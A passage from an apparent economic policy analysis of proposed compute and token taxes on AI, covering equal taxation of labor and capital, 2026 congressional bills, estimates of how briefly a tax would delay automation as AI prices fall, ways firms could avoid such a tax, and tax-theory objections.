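Equal taxation removes a bias but leaves the pace of automation to firms. If AI gets cheaper every year, firms will automate faster even under equal rates. Someone who wants only equal treatment has no reason to object to this, but someone who wants automation to slow down would still want a compute tax.

In practice, a compute tax could also roughly achieve equality if the government chose the right rate, but that rate depends on what "equal" means. In the call-center example, where a firm replaces ten workers with a $300,000 AI service, three definitions of the word lead to very different taxes.

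| Meaning of "equal" | Extra tax needed | As a share of the AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| The return on the operator's equipment bears the same 25.5% rate as labor | $6,560 | 2.2% |
| The AI service replaces the employer's lost payroll tax | $38,250 | 12.75% |
| The AI service brings in as much tax as the ten jobs did | $125,900 | 42% |

The first definition is closest to what Johnson and his co-authors propose, which is equal marginal tax rates on hiring and investment. The second is Rajan's. The third, which resembles the robot tax Gates proposed in 2017, sets the tax too high because the AI provider's staff and owners also pay tax out of the $300,000.

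A 10 percent tax on the AI bill, or $30,000, would be more than four times what the first definition requires but less than what the second requires. These amounts depend on the example's assumption that the operator uses $400,000 of equipment for this customer. With twice as much equipment, the rate required by the first definition would double to 4.4 percent. But by Johnson's published standard, equality would justify only a low compute tax, and a tax high enough to slow automation noticeably would need a further reason.

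Lowering the tax on labor could also make the tax treatment of labor and AI more equal. If wages stayed the same, abolishing the employer's payroll tax would reduce the call center's saving from automation by $38,250, as much as a 12.75 percent tax on its AI bill would. The payroll tax cut would not raise the price of AI for anyone, which is an advantage of the approach in *Power and Progress*. However, a compute tax could hardly pay for the cut. Michel puts projected AI spending at $1.4 trillion, and a 10 percent tax on all of it would raise $140 billion, a small part of the lost payroll tax revenue, even if the tax did not reduce spending.

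To get from equal taxation to a compute tax, Johnson must therefore also argue that firms would automate too much or too fast even if tax rates were equal, and that taxing all computing is an acceptable way to restrain them.

Johnson's own work gives some support for the first part. In the 2026 paper, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson write that if AI automates many core roles, as they think likely, the harm to workers will be greater if it happens quickly. In their 2023 memo, they argue that "a country is not a business" because a society benefits from having adults in productive work, through a stronger tax base and greater social cohesion, while an employer has little reason to care about either. The wage premium is a third reason, and the best measured. Because of it, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's model taxes capital more than labor, not just equally.

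These reasons call for different taxes. If wage premiums lead firms to automate too much, the tax should last as long as the premiums do. If automation is too fast, the tax should be temporary, starting high and falling once displaced workers have had time to find other work. Johnson spoke of slowing automation, which fits the second reason better, but he has not said how long the tax should last or what people should do with the extra time.

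None of this supports the second part of the premise. Someone could agree that firms automate too fast and still think a tax on all computing is the wrong response.

### What else a compute tax would make more expensive

The automation tax in Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's research would exempt tasks that machines do much better than people, and it wouldn't affect work that no person would otherwise do. A compute tax would apply to both, which is why Restrepo opposes it.

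Drug discovery is one of Johnson's examples. Under a 10 percent tax, a laboratory with $1 million to spend on processing could buy about 9 percent less of it. The laboratory would test fewer candidate drugs without saving any worker's job. The same is true of a weather service that runs fewer forecasts.

Restrepo's objection also applies, though less strongly, to the equal taxation Johnson has proposed. Ending bonus depreciation would raise data center costs for the laboratory as well as the call center. But in the call-center example, matching the tax rate on labor would raise the AI bill by only about 2 percent. If the government also cut payroll taxes, the laboratory would pay less to employ its chemists.

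The problem is more awkward for Johnson when the tax falls on tools he wants to encourage. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson imagine two AI systems for aircraft maintenance. One uses helmet cameras and thermal sensors to guide people with no specialized training through repairs, so that the airline no longer needs certified mechanics. The other assists trained mechanics, who send it photographs, diagnostic data and notes. It suggests tests, completes the paperwork and offers practice cases for learning new skills. If each system uses $1,000 of processing a month, a 10 percent tax adds $100 to the cost of both, and it adds more to the cost of the mechanics' assistant if that system analyzes more data.

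In their 2023 memo, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite an experiment in which programmers finished a task about 56 percent faster with an AI assistant. They also cite a study of customer service agents whose productivity rose by about 14 percent when AI gave them background information. New agents reached in three months a level of skill that had previously taken ten months. The call center that keeps its ten workers might use this kind of tool.

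Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson add that these tools automate and assist at the same time. AI writes the first draft of a reply, which used to be the agent's job, and the agent then corrects it. So even with a well-designed automation tax, officials would have trouble deciding how much of the bill to tax.

In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson explain why this is harder than taxing pollution. By the 1980s, scientists could estimate how much greenhouse gas each source of energy emits, so governments could base carbon taxes and subsidies on the harm itself. No one has a similar measure of how a digital tool affects wages and jobs. The amount of computing is easy to measure, but it is more like a factory's energy use than its pollution.

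Gordon and Patel object that taxing the processing used for training would discourage the work that improves models. Training displaces no workers until someone uses the finished model, so a tax on use would be closer to Johnson's aim than a tax on chips, which covers both training and use.

Brynjolfsson's alternative, correcting the imbalance between taxes on workers and machines, avoids much of this. Johnson recommended something close to it in 2023, and most of the evidence in his publications supports Brynjolfsson's position at least as well as it supports a compute tax.

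Restrepo also warned that heavy taxation could push AI development out of the United States, as PYMNTS reports. This is a serious risk for a tax on American data centers, because a company can build its next one in another country. The risk is smaller for a tax on use. Irwin and colleagues would charge their token tax at the point of sale, so an American customer would owe the same amount wherever the provider hosts the model. An employer could still avoid the tax by moving its whole call center abroad.

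### A possible reply from Johnson

Johnson could answer that the better-targeted tax doesn't exist. Acemoglu has conceded that the automation tax needs more thought before anyone could use it, and *Power and Progress* calls such taxes impractical for now. But AI providers already meter and bill the use of their models. A government that waits for a precise tax instead of using a crude one may end up with no tax at all.

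Johnson could also point out that circumstances have changed since 2023, when he and Acemoglu said that automation taxes might become necessary if gentler policies failed. In 2025 Congress widened the gap between tax rates on labor and capital by making full bonus depreciation permanent, and by February 2026 Johnson thought that AI was not on a pro-worker path. A compute tax would also meet one objection in the book, that a robot tax misses software, because it would cover software that runs on the taxed chips.

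The government could limit the damage by refunding the tax for uses it wants to protect. Officials can identify a hospital, a school or a research laboratory, even if they cannot identify every displaced worker. In both 2023 and 2026, Johnson and his co-authors singled out health care and education as areas where policy could encourage helpful AI, partly because governments pay for so much of both.

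This is a reasonable defense of a compute tax as something "to consider," the words in the longer version of his remark, but a weaker case for adopting one. A refund for hospitals would also cover a hospital that replaces its billing clerks, while an airline that buys the mechanics' assistant would get nothing. A crude tax is better than no tax only if the automation it prevents does more harm than the useful computing it prevents does good. The gentler policies also haven't really failed, since Congress hasn't tried them. A government willing to pass a compute tax could instead end bonus depreciation for data centers without creating a new tax base or finding a way to count tokens.

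### Proposals in Congress and their status

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), a survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists a token tax, a tax on computer equipment and equal taxation of labor and capital as three separate options. The distinction is useful for understanding the main American proposals of 2026, because few of their sponsors share Johnson's main goal.

In the table's first row, the tax base comes from Michel and the purpose from PYMNTS. The details of the congressional proposals come mostly from Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) and CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*.

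| Sponsor | What the government would tax | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yang, former presidential candidate | Computing power | Payments to ordinary people |
| Rep. Greg Casar | Tokens or revenue from AI services | Public jobs and slower job losses |
| Sen. Elizabeth Warren | Energy that data centers use | Health care, jobs and education |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | Data centers, through fewer tax breaks and a new excise tax | Making data centers pay for disruption, with some help for displaced workers |
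| Sen. Bernie Sanders | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, once, at 50% | Giving the public shares in the companies |

Casar comes closest to Johnson's stated aim. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (May 2026), he writes that slower adoption of AI by large companies would be "a feature as much as a bug," because it would give workers more time to adapt. He also makes the equal-taxation argument, complaining that employers save payroll tax when they automate a job. He wants the tax to be based on both tokens and the underlying computing power, so that companies cannot avoid it by changing how they count tokens.

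The bill he introduced in August with Reps. Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs has a different safeguard. AI companies would owe 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, whichever is more. Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and would rise with unemployment above that level. The money would pay for a Work Protection Administration that creates jobs in areas such as construction, child care and elder care.

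According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the tax would help cancel out the tax break for automating a job. At the starting rates, it would cancel little of that break. A 3 percent tax on the call center's $300,000 AI bill is $9,000, less than a quarter of the $38,250 in payroll tax that the firm saves. The firm's total saving from automation, $238,250 a year, would hardly change. Because the rate rises only after unemployment does, the tax would be lowest while firms were making their first decisions to replace workers. The tax is better designed to pay for jobs after AI has displaced workers than to slow the displacement.

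Wyden's draft is closer to Johnson's earlier proposals. Leddy explains in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the Democratic staff of Wyden's committee suggested ending the federal tax incentives available to data centers, including 100 percent bonus depreciation. Most of the tax gap depends on that deduction, so ending it for data centers might bring them fairly close to equal taxation, though office computers and factory robots would still qualify for it.

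Sen. Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act is more literally a compute tax, since it puts a price on "computational processing." But Leahey (2026) points out that the bill defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data. This unit measures the amount of data, not the work a computer does with it. A two-megabyte photograph would count as about 200 units and a ten-page letter as two or three, even if the AI only stored the photograph and spent an hour analyzing the letter.

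Revenue matters more to most of these sponsors than to Johnson, but how much these taxes would raise is uncertain. Korinek doubts that a compute tax would raise much, and Gordon and Patel add that a tax on training would raise less as developers learn to train models with less processing. A token tax would also raise less if providers can do the same work with fewer tokens, which is one reason Casar proposes an alternative charge on revenue.

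Congress does not appear to have enacted a compute tax, a token tax or equal tax rates for workers and machines by early December 2026. The House received Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, on August 6 and referred it to committee (U.S. Congress, 2026). In mid-September, St. George reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon (*AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

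## How much a compute tax would slow automation

A 20 percent compute tax would probably delay automation by weeks rather than years, because AI prices are falling fast enough to soon offset it. Companies could also avoid some of the tax by computing abroad or on their own machines.

### The delay from a 20 percent tax

A compute tax raises the price of processing power, and therefore the cost of having a machine do a task. This delays the point at which the machine becomes cheaper than the worker.

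Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and an AI system that could do the same job costs $100,000, but its cost halves every year. Without a tax, the system is as cheap as the worker after one year. If half of its cost is compute and the government taxes compute at 20 percent, the system costs $110,000 at the start and takes about 50 days longer to reach $50,000. The general formula is:

delay in years = ln(1 + s × t) / g

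| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Compute's share of the cost of the automated task, before tax | 0.5 |
| t | Tax rate on compute | 0.2 |
| g | Continuous yearly rate at which that cost falls | 0.693 (the cost halves each year) |

The tax multiplies the cost by 1 + s × t, which is 1.1 here. If the cost falls at a continuous rate g, the decline cancels that increase after ln(1.1)/g years. This delay doesn't depend on the worker's pay or the machine's starting cost. If the cost fell by only 10 percent a year, g would be about 0.105 and the delay about 11 months.

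A constant tax delays the automation of every task by the same 50 days, whether firms would otherwise automate it next year or in ten years. After that delay, firms automate just as fast as they would have without the tax.

To slow the pace of automation, the tax would have to keep rising. If costs halve every year and the government wants the cost including tax to fall by only a quarter a year, the tax has to make automated work 1.5 times as expensive after one year, 2.25 times after two and about 3.4 times after three. If compute makes up half the cost before tax, the tax rates on compute would be 100, 250 and 475 percent. By comparison, the tax in Casar's bill starts at only 3 percent of AI revenue.

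Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* likens a tax meant to slow AI to the cigarette taxes of several dollars a pack that many states charge. A cigarette tax can work at a steady rate because cigarettes don't halve in price every year.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The value of g depends on the price of AI at a constant level of ability. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated this price in *The Price of Progress* by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a standard test by the price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On a test of difficult science questions, the factor ranged from 1.7 for the lowest scores to 31 for the highest.

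The next table applies the formula to these rates, assuming that the whole cost of the automated task falls as fast as the price of AI.

| Yearly fall in cost | 20% tax, compute is half of the cost | 20% tax, compute is the whole cost | 100% tax, compute is half of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 10% | 330 days | 632 days | 1,405 days |
| By a factor of 1.7 | 66 days | 125 days | 279 days |
| By half | 50 days | 96 days | 214 days |
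| By a factor of 5 | 22 days | 41 days | 92 days |
| By a factor of 10 | 15 days | 29 days | 64 days |
| By a factor of 31 | 10 days | 19 days | 43 days |

Earlier estimates of the fall in prices were even higher. The research group Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Gundlach and colleagues get lower figures partly because they count the cost of running the whole test, and newer models often cost less per token but use many more tokens to reach an answer.

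Prices kept falling in 2026. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), published by Axios, reports that one index of token prices fell 54 percent between late May and October, from $2.07 per million tokens to less than $1. Part of that fall came from customers switching to cheaper models, but providers also cut their prices. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) describes the largest cut, which OpenAI made in July when it lowered the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to 20 cents per million input tokens, five weeks after announcing it. A 20 percent tax would have raised the new price to 24 cents, and restoring the old price would have taken a 400 percent tax.

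Du (2026) finds slower trends in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. Token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which would make the delay 55 or 78 days if compute is half of the cost. Prices for flagship models show almost no trend, because those that reason at length before answering cost far more than the rest. But Du tracks classes of models, and a firm automating a particular task doesn't have to keep buying the newest model.

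New abilities often start out expensive. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the most advanced models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, and mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one model on a set of puzzles. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent training methods work mainly by making models produce longer outputs, which would keep costs high. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability still falls fast.

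However, AI could get cheaper more slowly if the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic ends. Phillips's second article, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), reports that token prices plunged in 2026 partly because of that price war, even as the cost of renting GPUs rose. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost of AI by a factor of about 3 a year. At that rate, the 20 percent tax would delay automation by 32 days if compute were half of the cost. Even if algorithms stopped improving and costs fell only as fast as chips improve, the delay would be about three months.

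### Compute's share of the cost

No one seems to have published a general figure for s, and it varies from task to task. In the call-center example, the operator uses $400,000 of chips and buildings to provide a service that costs the firm $300,000 a year. If this equipment lasts five years, it loses $80,000 in value each year. Adding the operator's $32,000 return brings the total to $112,000, or 37 percent of the AI bill, before counting electricity.

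The share may be higher in practice. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Some of that spending pays for training rather than serving customers. According to Phillips, providing the AI industry's service costs more than customers pay for it.

A tax on a firm's AI bill has a wider base than a tax on compute, because the bill also covers the provider's staff and any profit. If the bill is the firm's only cost of automating, the taxed share of that cost, s, is 1. A 10 percent tax on the bill then causes the same 50-day delay as a 20 percent tax on compute that makes up half of the cost.

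Compute's share of the cost matters less when the other costs of automation are fixed. Suppose replacing the $50,000 worker takes $20,000 a year of checking by another employee, plus $60,000 of compute whose price halves every year. Without a tax, the firm automates after one year, when compute costs $30,000. A 20 percent tax raises the starting cost of compute to $72,000 and delays automation by 96 days, the same as if compute were the entire cost. Only the fall in compute prices can offset the tax, so the delay becomes ln(1 + t)/g, where g is now the rate at which compute gets cheaper.

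AI spending can be large compared with wages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, twelve times the daily wage of one of the call-center workers. A 20 percent tax would add $480 a day. But these researchers are among the heaviest AI users in the world, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. Among ordinary businesses, token spending was flat in August and September 2026 even as use grew. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the spending-management company Ramp, told Phillips that the firms using AI most are slowing their spending fastest, because "you can use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done."

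### Limits of the estimate

The formula holds only if price is what delays automation. Often the obstacle is that AI can't yet do the task well enough. By the time it can, it may cost so much less than a worker that the tax causes no delay. That is why a 10 percent tax would not change the call center's decision. Firms also take time to reorganize after a machine becomes cheaper, so a delay of a few weeks might be hard to notice.

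The formula also assumes that users pay the whole tax. In a price war, providers may absorb part of it to keep their customers. Chip owners may also bear some of it while chips are scarce. If nobody can produce more chips this year, owners will still rent out the ones they have, but for less if the tax reduces what customers are willing to pay. Lower rents would protect users from the tax at first, though owners with customers in untaxed countries would have less reason to cut them.

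Data from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, allow a rough estimate of how much a tax would reduce AI use. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that the platform's average price per token fell 83 percent between early January and mid-November. By the article's measure of price elasticity, a 1 percent change in price went with a 5.5 percent change in use in the second quarter and a 1.2 percent change in the fourth. At the fourth-quarter rate, a 20 percent tax that users paid in full would reduce use by about a fifth. But use was growing by 39 percent every four weeks, fast enough to make up that loss in less than three weeks. Better models and new customers also contributed to this growth, so the elasticity figures probably overstate the response to price.

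The biggest uncertainty is whether a tax would slow technical progress. If it reduced g by 5 percent, a task four years from automation would arrive about 77 days later on top of the fixed delay, and a task eight years away about 154 days later. Unlike the fixed delay, this one would grow over time, so even a constant tax would reduce the pace of automation. Albrecht suggests that a tax could slow progress if chip makers learn by producing, because selling fewer chips now would make later ones more expensive. He adds that this learning may happen mostly inside the chip company Nvidia. Nobody has measured how strongly a compute tax would affect g.

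### Taxing chips and taxing use

A tax on chips would directly affect training. If it raised the cost of compute by 20 percent, a developer with a fixed budget could buy about 17 percent less. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the tax would delay a training run of any given size by about 41 days. If developers' budgets stopped growing, they would depend on chips getting better, and performance per dollar rises by only 49 percent a year, so making up for the tax would take five and a half months.

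The effect on firms that use AI would depend on how much of the tax was added to their bills. In the call-center example, the 3 percent tax on chips and data centers equals 4 percent of the AI bill. If AI costs halve every year, that tax would delay automation by 21 days, compared with 50 days for a 10 percent tax on the bill.

A chip tax could matter within a few years, even though operators would keep running the chips they already have. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that continues, chips less than a year old will make up about 60 percent of all the computing power sold to date. The tax would take longer to affect new data centers, since a large one takes about two years to build.

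A token tax raises prices immediately but doesn't cover training. It could even encourage more training, because a model trained to answer in fewer tokens saves its users tax. A developer's own use of AI would also go untaxed, since OpenAI, for example, doesn't sell its researchers the tokens they use. That research helps make AI cheaper, so a token tax would affect much of g only by reducing what developers expect to earn.

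Irwin and colleagues also consider a tax on floating-point operations, the steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. They prefer tokens as a measure of the economic value that AI displaces. If a developer finds a way to produce the same 1,000-token website with half as many operations, the tax on operations halves. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a fixed charge per operation would yield about two-thirds less tax on the same task each year.

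A fixed charge per token would instead rise as a share of the price as prices fell. A charge of 20 cents per million tokens would have been about 10 percent of the average price in late May 2026 and more than 20 percent by October. Slowing the pace of automation requires a rising tax, but the rate of this one would depend on AI companies' pricing decisions rather than on any judgment about how fast automation should go. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) relates a similar objection by Dave Friedman to the businessman Mark Cuban's proposal for a federal charge on tokens. Friedman argues that when prices fall so fast, a fixed rate will either become confiscatory or soon amount to nothing.

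### Data centers abroad and imported AI

Each form of the tax leaves a different way out:

| | Training | AI service from a US data center | AI service from abroad | Model on a firm's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on US chips and data centers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it covers all owners |
| Token tax at the point of sale | No | Yes | Yes, if it covers imports | No |
| Tax on purchases of server time | Yes, on rented servers | Yes, on rented servers | Yes, if it covers imports | No |
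| Tax on data centers' electricity | Yes | Yes | No | Only in a data center |

A US tax could realistically drive data centers abroad. ITIF points out that AI companies are already looking at Brazil and Mexico as American officials resist new construction, and that the United Arab Emirates wants to become a hub. Albrecht expects training in particular to move to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever else electricity is cheap and taxes are low. Training can happen far from customers because they aren't waiting for an answer while it runs.

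The 3 percent tax in the call-center example raises the yearly cost of the operator's equipment by about 11 percent, enough to affect where the operator builds its next data center. If it built abroad, the call center would still automate by using the foreign AI service, and the United States would lose the data center without keeping the jobs. A tax on domestic hardware therefore slows automation less the longer it lasts.

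Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey taxes on chips, tokens and capital and conclude that many would require international cooperation. Without it, they expect companies to avoid the taxes by using tax havens and creative transfers between their subsidiaries. A worldwide agreement on a compute tax seems unlikely while governments are competing for data centers.

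Their survey also includes an idea from a proposal for a public fund, to which each company would contribute according to its sales in the country. A chip tax could use the same rule. A company with $10 billion of AI equipment worldwide and 60 percent of its AI sales in the United States would owe tax on $6 billion, wherever the equipment was, so moving a data center to Mexico would not lower its tax. The tax authority would need reliable figures on equipment in other countries, but only for the few companies that own most of it.

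A token tax at the point of sale is harder to escape by moving. It would also cover foreign providers, which answers the objection from Friedman and Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, that taxing only domestic providers subsidizes foreign ones. If a foreign provider refused to register, the government could require its business customers to pay the tax, as many countries already do for value-added tax on imported services. This should work well for large firms, which keep invoices to deduct the cost.

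A percentage tax on AI services works less well inside a multinational company. A subsidiary abroad could buy the AI and supply it to the American parent for very little, so the tax would raise almost nothing. Growiec and colleagues note that the price of AI services is easier to manipulate than the rent on physical equipment. Tax authorities already require related companies to charge each other market prices, but those prices are hard to establish when they can fall by half in a few months.

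Countries that import most of their AI could also face retaliation for taxing it. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services, and they suggest that a group of countries act together. Doing so might protect a European token tax, but it matters little for an American one, because most leading AI providers outside China are American.

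Wossnig's remedy is meant to capture profit rather than slow automation. In his model of a country that imports AI, most of the lasting profit goes to foreign owners as a licence fee, and compute and token taxes largely miss it. He finds that only a tax on AI revenue earned in the country, or on the fee as it crosses the border, reaches that profit. But to slow automation, a tax has to raise the price customers pay for AI. A tax that takes only the owner's surplus profit leaves that price unchanged, so firms would automate on the same schedule.

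### Models on a firm's own machines

A firm can avoid a token tax by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on its own computers. The firm then buys no tokens, so there is no sale to tax.

A firm that switches to an open-weight model to avoid the tax has to accept somewhat older capabilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. A firm that needs the newest model for difficult work might rather pay a 20 percent tax than wait that long. An older model may be good enough for answering routine calls, and companies are already switching to open-weight models to save money. Most of these companies probably rent the models from a host that bills by the token, and a tax could cover the host. But a high enough tax would give large firms a reason to buy their own chips.

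Irwin and colleagues accept that their tax doesn't yet reach such firms. They recommend research on an international registry of advanced chips and on hardware that can report how its owner uses it. A registry looks feasible for data-center chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from a few manufacturers. It would show who owns the chips but not whether they are used to answer customers or to test drugs. The reporting hardware could in principle show more, but it would have to work on every chip without exposing confidential data. It would also create the kind of system for monitoring AI use that Luckey objects to.

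A simpler solution is to tax the chips when a firm buys them. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining a token tax with a tax on computing operations, and a chip tax could fill the same gap. The government could refund the chip tax to companies that sell AI services, since their customers already pay tax on the tokens. But a firm could still avoid the chip tax by running its own model on servers rented abroad, so the tax would also have to cover imported server time. These taxes would also miss small models run on ordinary laptops, unless the government taxed laptops too.

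### Defining and metering taxable compute

Lawmakers also have to define which computing to tax. A GPU that trains a language model should clearly count, but Albrecht asks about one that renders a video game, a laptop running code and a phone that corrects spelling. Companies will relabel their computing to avoid a narrow definition, while a broad one would cover everything that has a processor. He expects every exemption to attract lobbyists. Faivre and Cen give a harder case. A search engine uses electricity to produce results, and the data from those searches may later help train an AI model, so it isn't obvious whether that electricity is for AI.

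Measuring use in tokens avoids some of these questions because a video game doesn't produce any. But AI companies write their own tokenizers, so they can change the number of tokens without changing the service. They could also underreport hidden reasoning tokens, which a model produces before its visible answer, or charge for an expensive model while running a cheap one.

Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of checks. First, the company that operates the servers would compare the AI provider's reported tokens with its own records. If that check failed, the provider would owe a standard amount of tax based on average use for that type of model. As a last resort, outside auditors would get access to the model itself. They concede that the first two stages are unsolved research problems, so a tax today would depend on the third, the most intrusive. The first stage also requires the server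 company to be independent of the AI provider, but companies like Google operate servers and provide AI themselves.

Most of these checks are unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the bill, as Irwin and colleagues propose. The tax authority then needs to know how much the customer paid, not how many tokens it used. A provider that underreported its revenue would contradict the records of its customers, who have good reason to report the full amount as a business expense. For the call center, the tax would be no harder to handle than an ordinary sales tax.

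The bill is less useful when AI is sold as part of another product. An office software subscription might include an AI assistant at no separate charge, and a company could price the software high and the AI at almost nothing. A standard amount per user would help in such cases. Irwin and colleagues borrow the idea from Norway's taxation of oil, but oil has a market price for each grade, while AI changes quickly. A standard amount set in late May 2026 from the average token price would have been double the correct amount by October. Officials could update it every month, but that would cause constant disputes with the companies.

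Lawmakers could also tax data centers without separating AI from other computing. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Utilities already meter electricity, so the tax is easy to collect and usage is hard to underreport. But the tax raises the cost of streaming a film as well as automating a call center, and a company can avoid it by building in another state.

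## Whether slower automation would leave people better off

A compute tax makes AI more expensive for as long as it lasts, even if it delays automation by only a few weeks. The case for one therefore depends on the fourth premise, that a slower pace would do more good than harm. The best-known results in tax theory suggest the opposite, since they imply that governments should tax what people buy and leave machines and other business inputs untaxed. Economists have since found several reasons to make an exception for automation, but most justify a temporary tax on replacing workers rather than a tax on all computing.

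### Steel and production efficiency

The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that even a government that badly needs money should avoid distorting how firms produce, a principle known as production efficiency. The heating company described earlier can pay a technician $100 to diagnose a fault or use a machine that costs $95. A 10 percent tax on the machine raises its cost to $104.50, so the company keeps the technician. The government collects nothing from the machine, and the diagnosis uses $100 worth of resources when $95 would have been enough. A tax on the finished repair would raise money and leave the company free to choose the cheaper method.

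This reasoning assumes that the technician's $100 is the true cost of the technician's time. If the job pays a wage premium and that time is worth only $74 elsewhere, society is better off when the company doesn't buy the machine. Preserving production efficiency is good advice when prices reflect true costs, and much of the argument over automation is about whether they do.

Korinek and Lockwood apply this principle when they compare a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. Steel went into railways, bridges and machines, so a tax on it would have made all of them more expensive. Albrecht approves of the comparison and adds that taxes on inputs compound. He says a 10 percent tariff on imported car parts becomes an effective 30 percent tax on the finished car. That seems too high if the government taxes the parts only once, since a 10 percent rise in their cost should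 raise the cost of the whole car by less than 10 percent.

A tax on every sale compounds. Suppose a server company sells $100 of processing to an AI provider, which adds $100 of its own costs and sells the result to a software company, which adds another $100 and sells to a customer. With a 10 percent tax on each sale, the customer pays $364 instead of $300, so the taxes raise the price by 21 percent.

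Taxing only the last sale would bring the price to $330. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend this in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the working paper behind the steel comparison. People would pay the tax on chatbot subscriptions, as many already do on streaming services, while factories and laboratories would buy AI untaxed. Governments could collect the tax through existing sales and value-added taxes.

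### The case against taxing capital

Chips and data centers are also capital. Under most tax theory, the ordinary return on capital should not be taxed, because taxing it penalizes people for waiting to spend. At 5 percent a year, $1,000 in savings grows to $4,322 in 30 years. With a 20 percent tax on each year's return, it grows to only $3,243, which is a quarter less, while the difference after one year is about 1 percent.

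A constant tax on consumption does not have this effect. A 25 percent tax on purchases takes 20 cents of every dollar people set aside for spending, whether they spend it now or in 30 years. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government can therefore always replace a tax on capital income with a higher tax on consumption, adjust the tax on labor, and leave nobody worse off.

Albrecht goes further and argues that a compute tax would hurt the workers it is supposed to help. If the owners of data centers can easily invest elsewhere, they respond to the tax by investing less, and workers bear it through lower wages. He compares the policy to taxing ladders to protect people who climb trees with their bare hands.

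The comparison works if AI makes workers more productive, as a ladder does. But if AI is more like a robot that picks coconuts by itself, taxing it may well raise the climbers' pay. The main dispute is over which of the two AI resembles, and the theorems about capital do not resolve it.

The next table lists the main results and the conditions under which they hold, based on the accounts by Korinek and Lockwood and by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*

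| Result | Implication | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and Mirrlees (1971) | Do not tax what firms use in production | The government can tax every good and every type of labor at its own rate |
| Atkinson and Stiglitz (1976) | Redistribute through taxes on earnings, and tax all goods equally, whether people buy them now or later | How people divide their spending does not depend on how much they work; workers differ in how much they produce, but not in what they can do |
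| Chamley (1986) and Judd (1985) | Do not tax capital in the long run | Workers are interchangeable, or the government can tax each type separately |
| Korinek and Lockwood (2026) | Replace taxes on capital income with taxes on consumption | Everyone can borrow; nobody's earning power changes relative to anyone else's; everyone adjusts their saving in the same proportion when the return changes |

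Automation makes several of these conditions less likely to hold. A clerk who loses a job to software has less earning power relative to an engineer than before, and may be unable to borrow. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge in their appendix that their reform might not make everyone better off in such cases. A tax office also cannot charge a clerk and an engineer different rates if they earn the same amount.

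Korinek and Lockwood also consider only taxes meant to raise revenue. They set aside taxes meant to steer technology or correct harm, and they accept that taxing a harmful activity can make an economy more efficient. Their comparison with steel is therefore a strong argument against taxing compute to raise revenue. It is a weaker argument against taxing compute to slow automation, as Johnson proposes, although he would still have to name the harm that the tax corrects.

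They would even tax computing eventually, if AI systems came to own most of the capital and reinvested what they earned instead of paying it out to people. A tax on consumption would then miss most of the economy. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 percent. This tax would be permanent and meant to give people a share of the growth. Growiec and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey of redistributive policies that once AI can do all essential work, sharing out the income from computing equipment and robots is among the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently.

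### How much harm a modest tax would do

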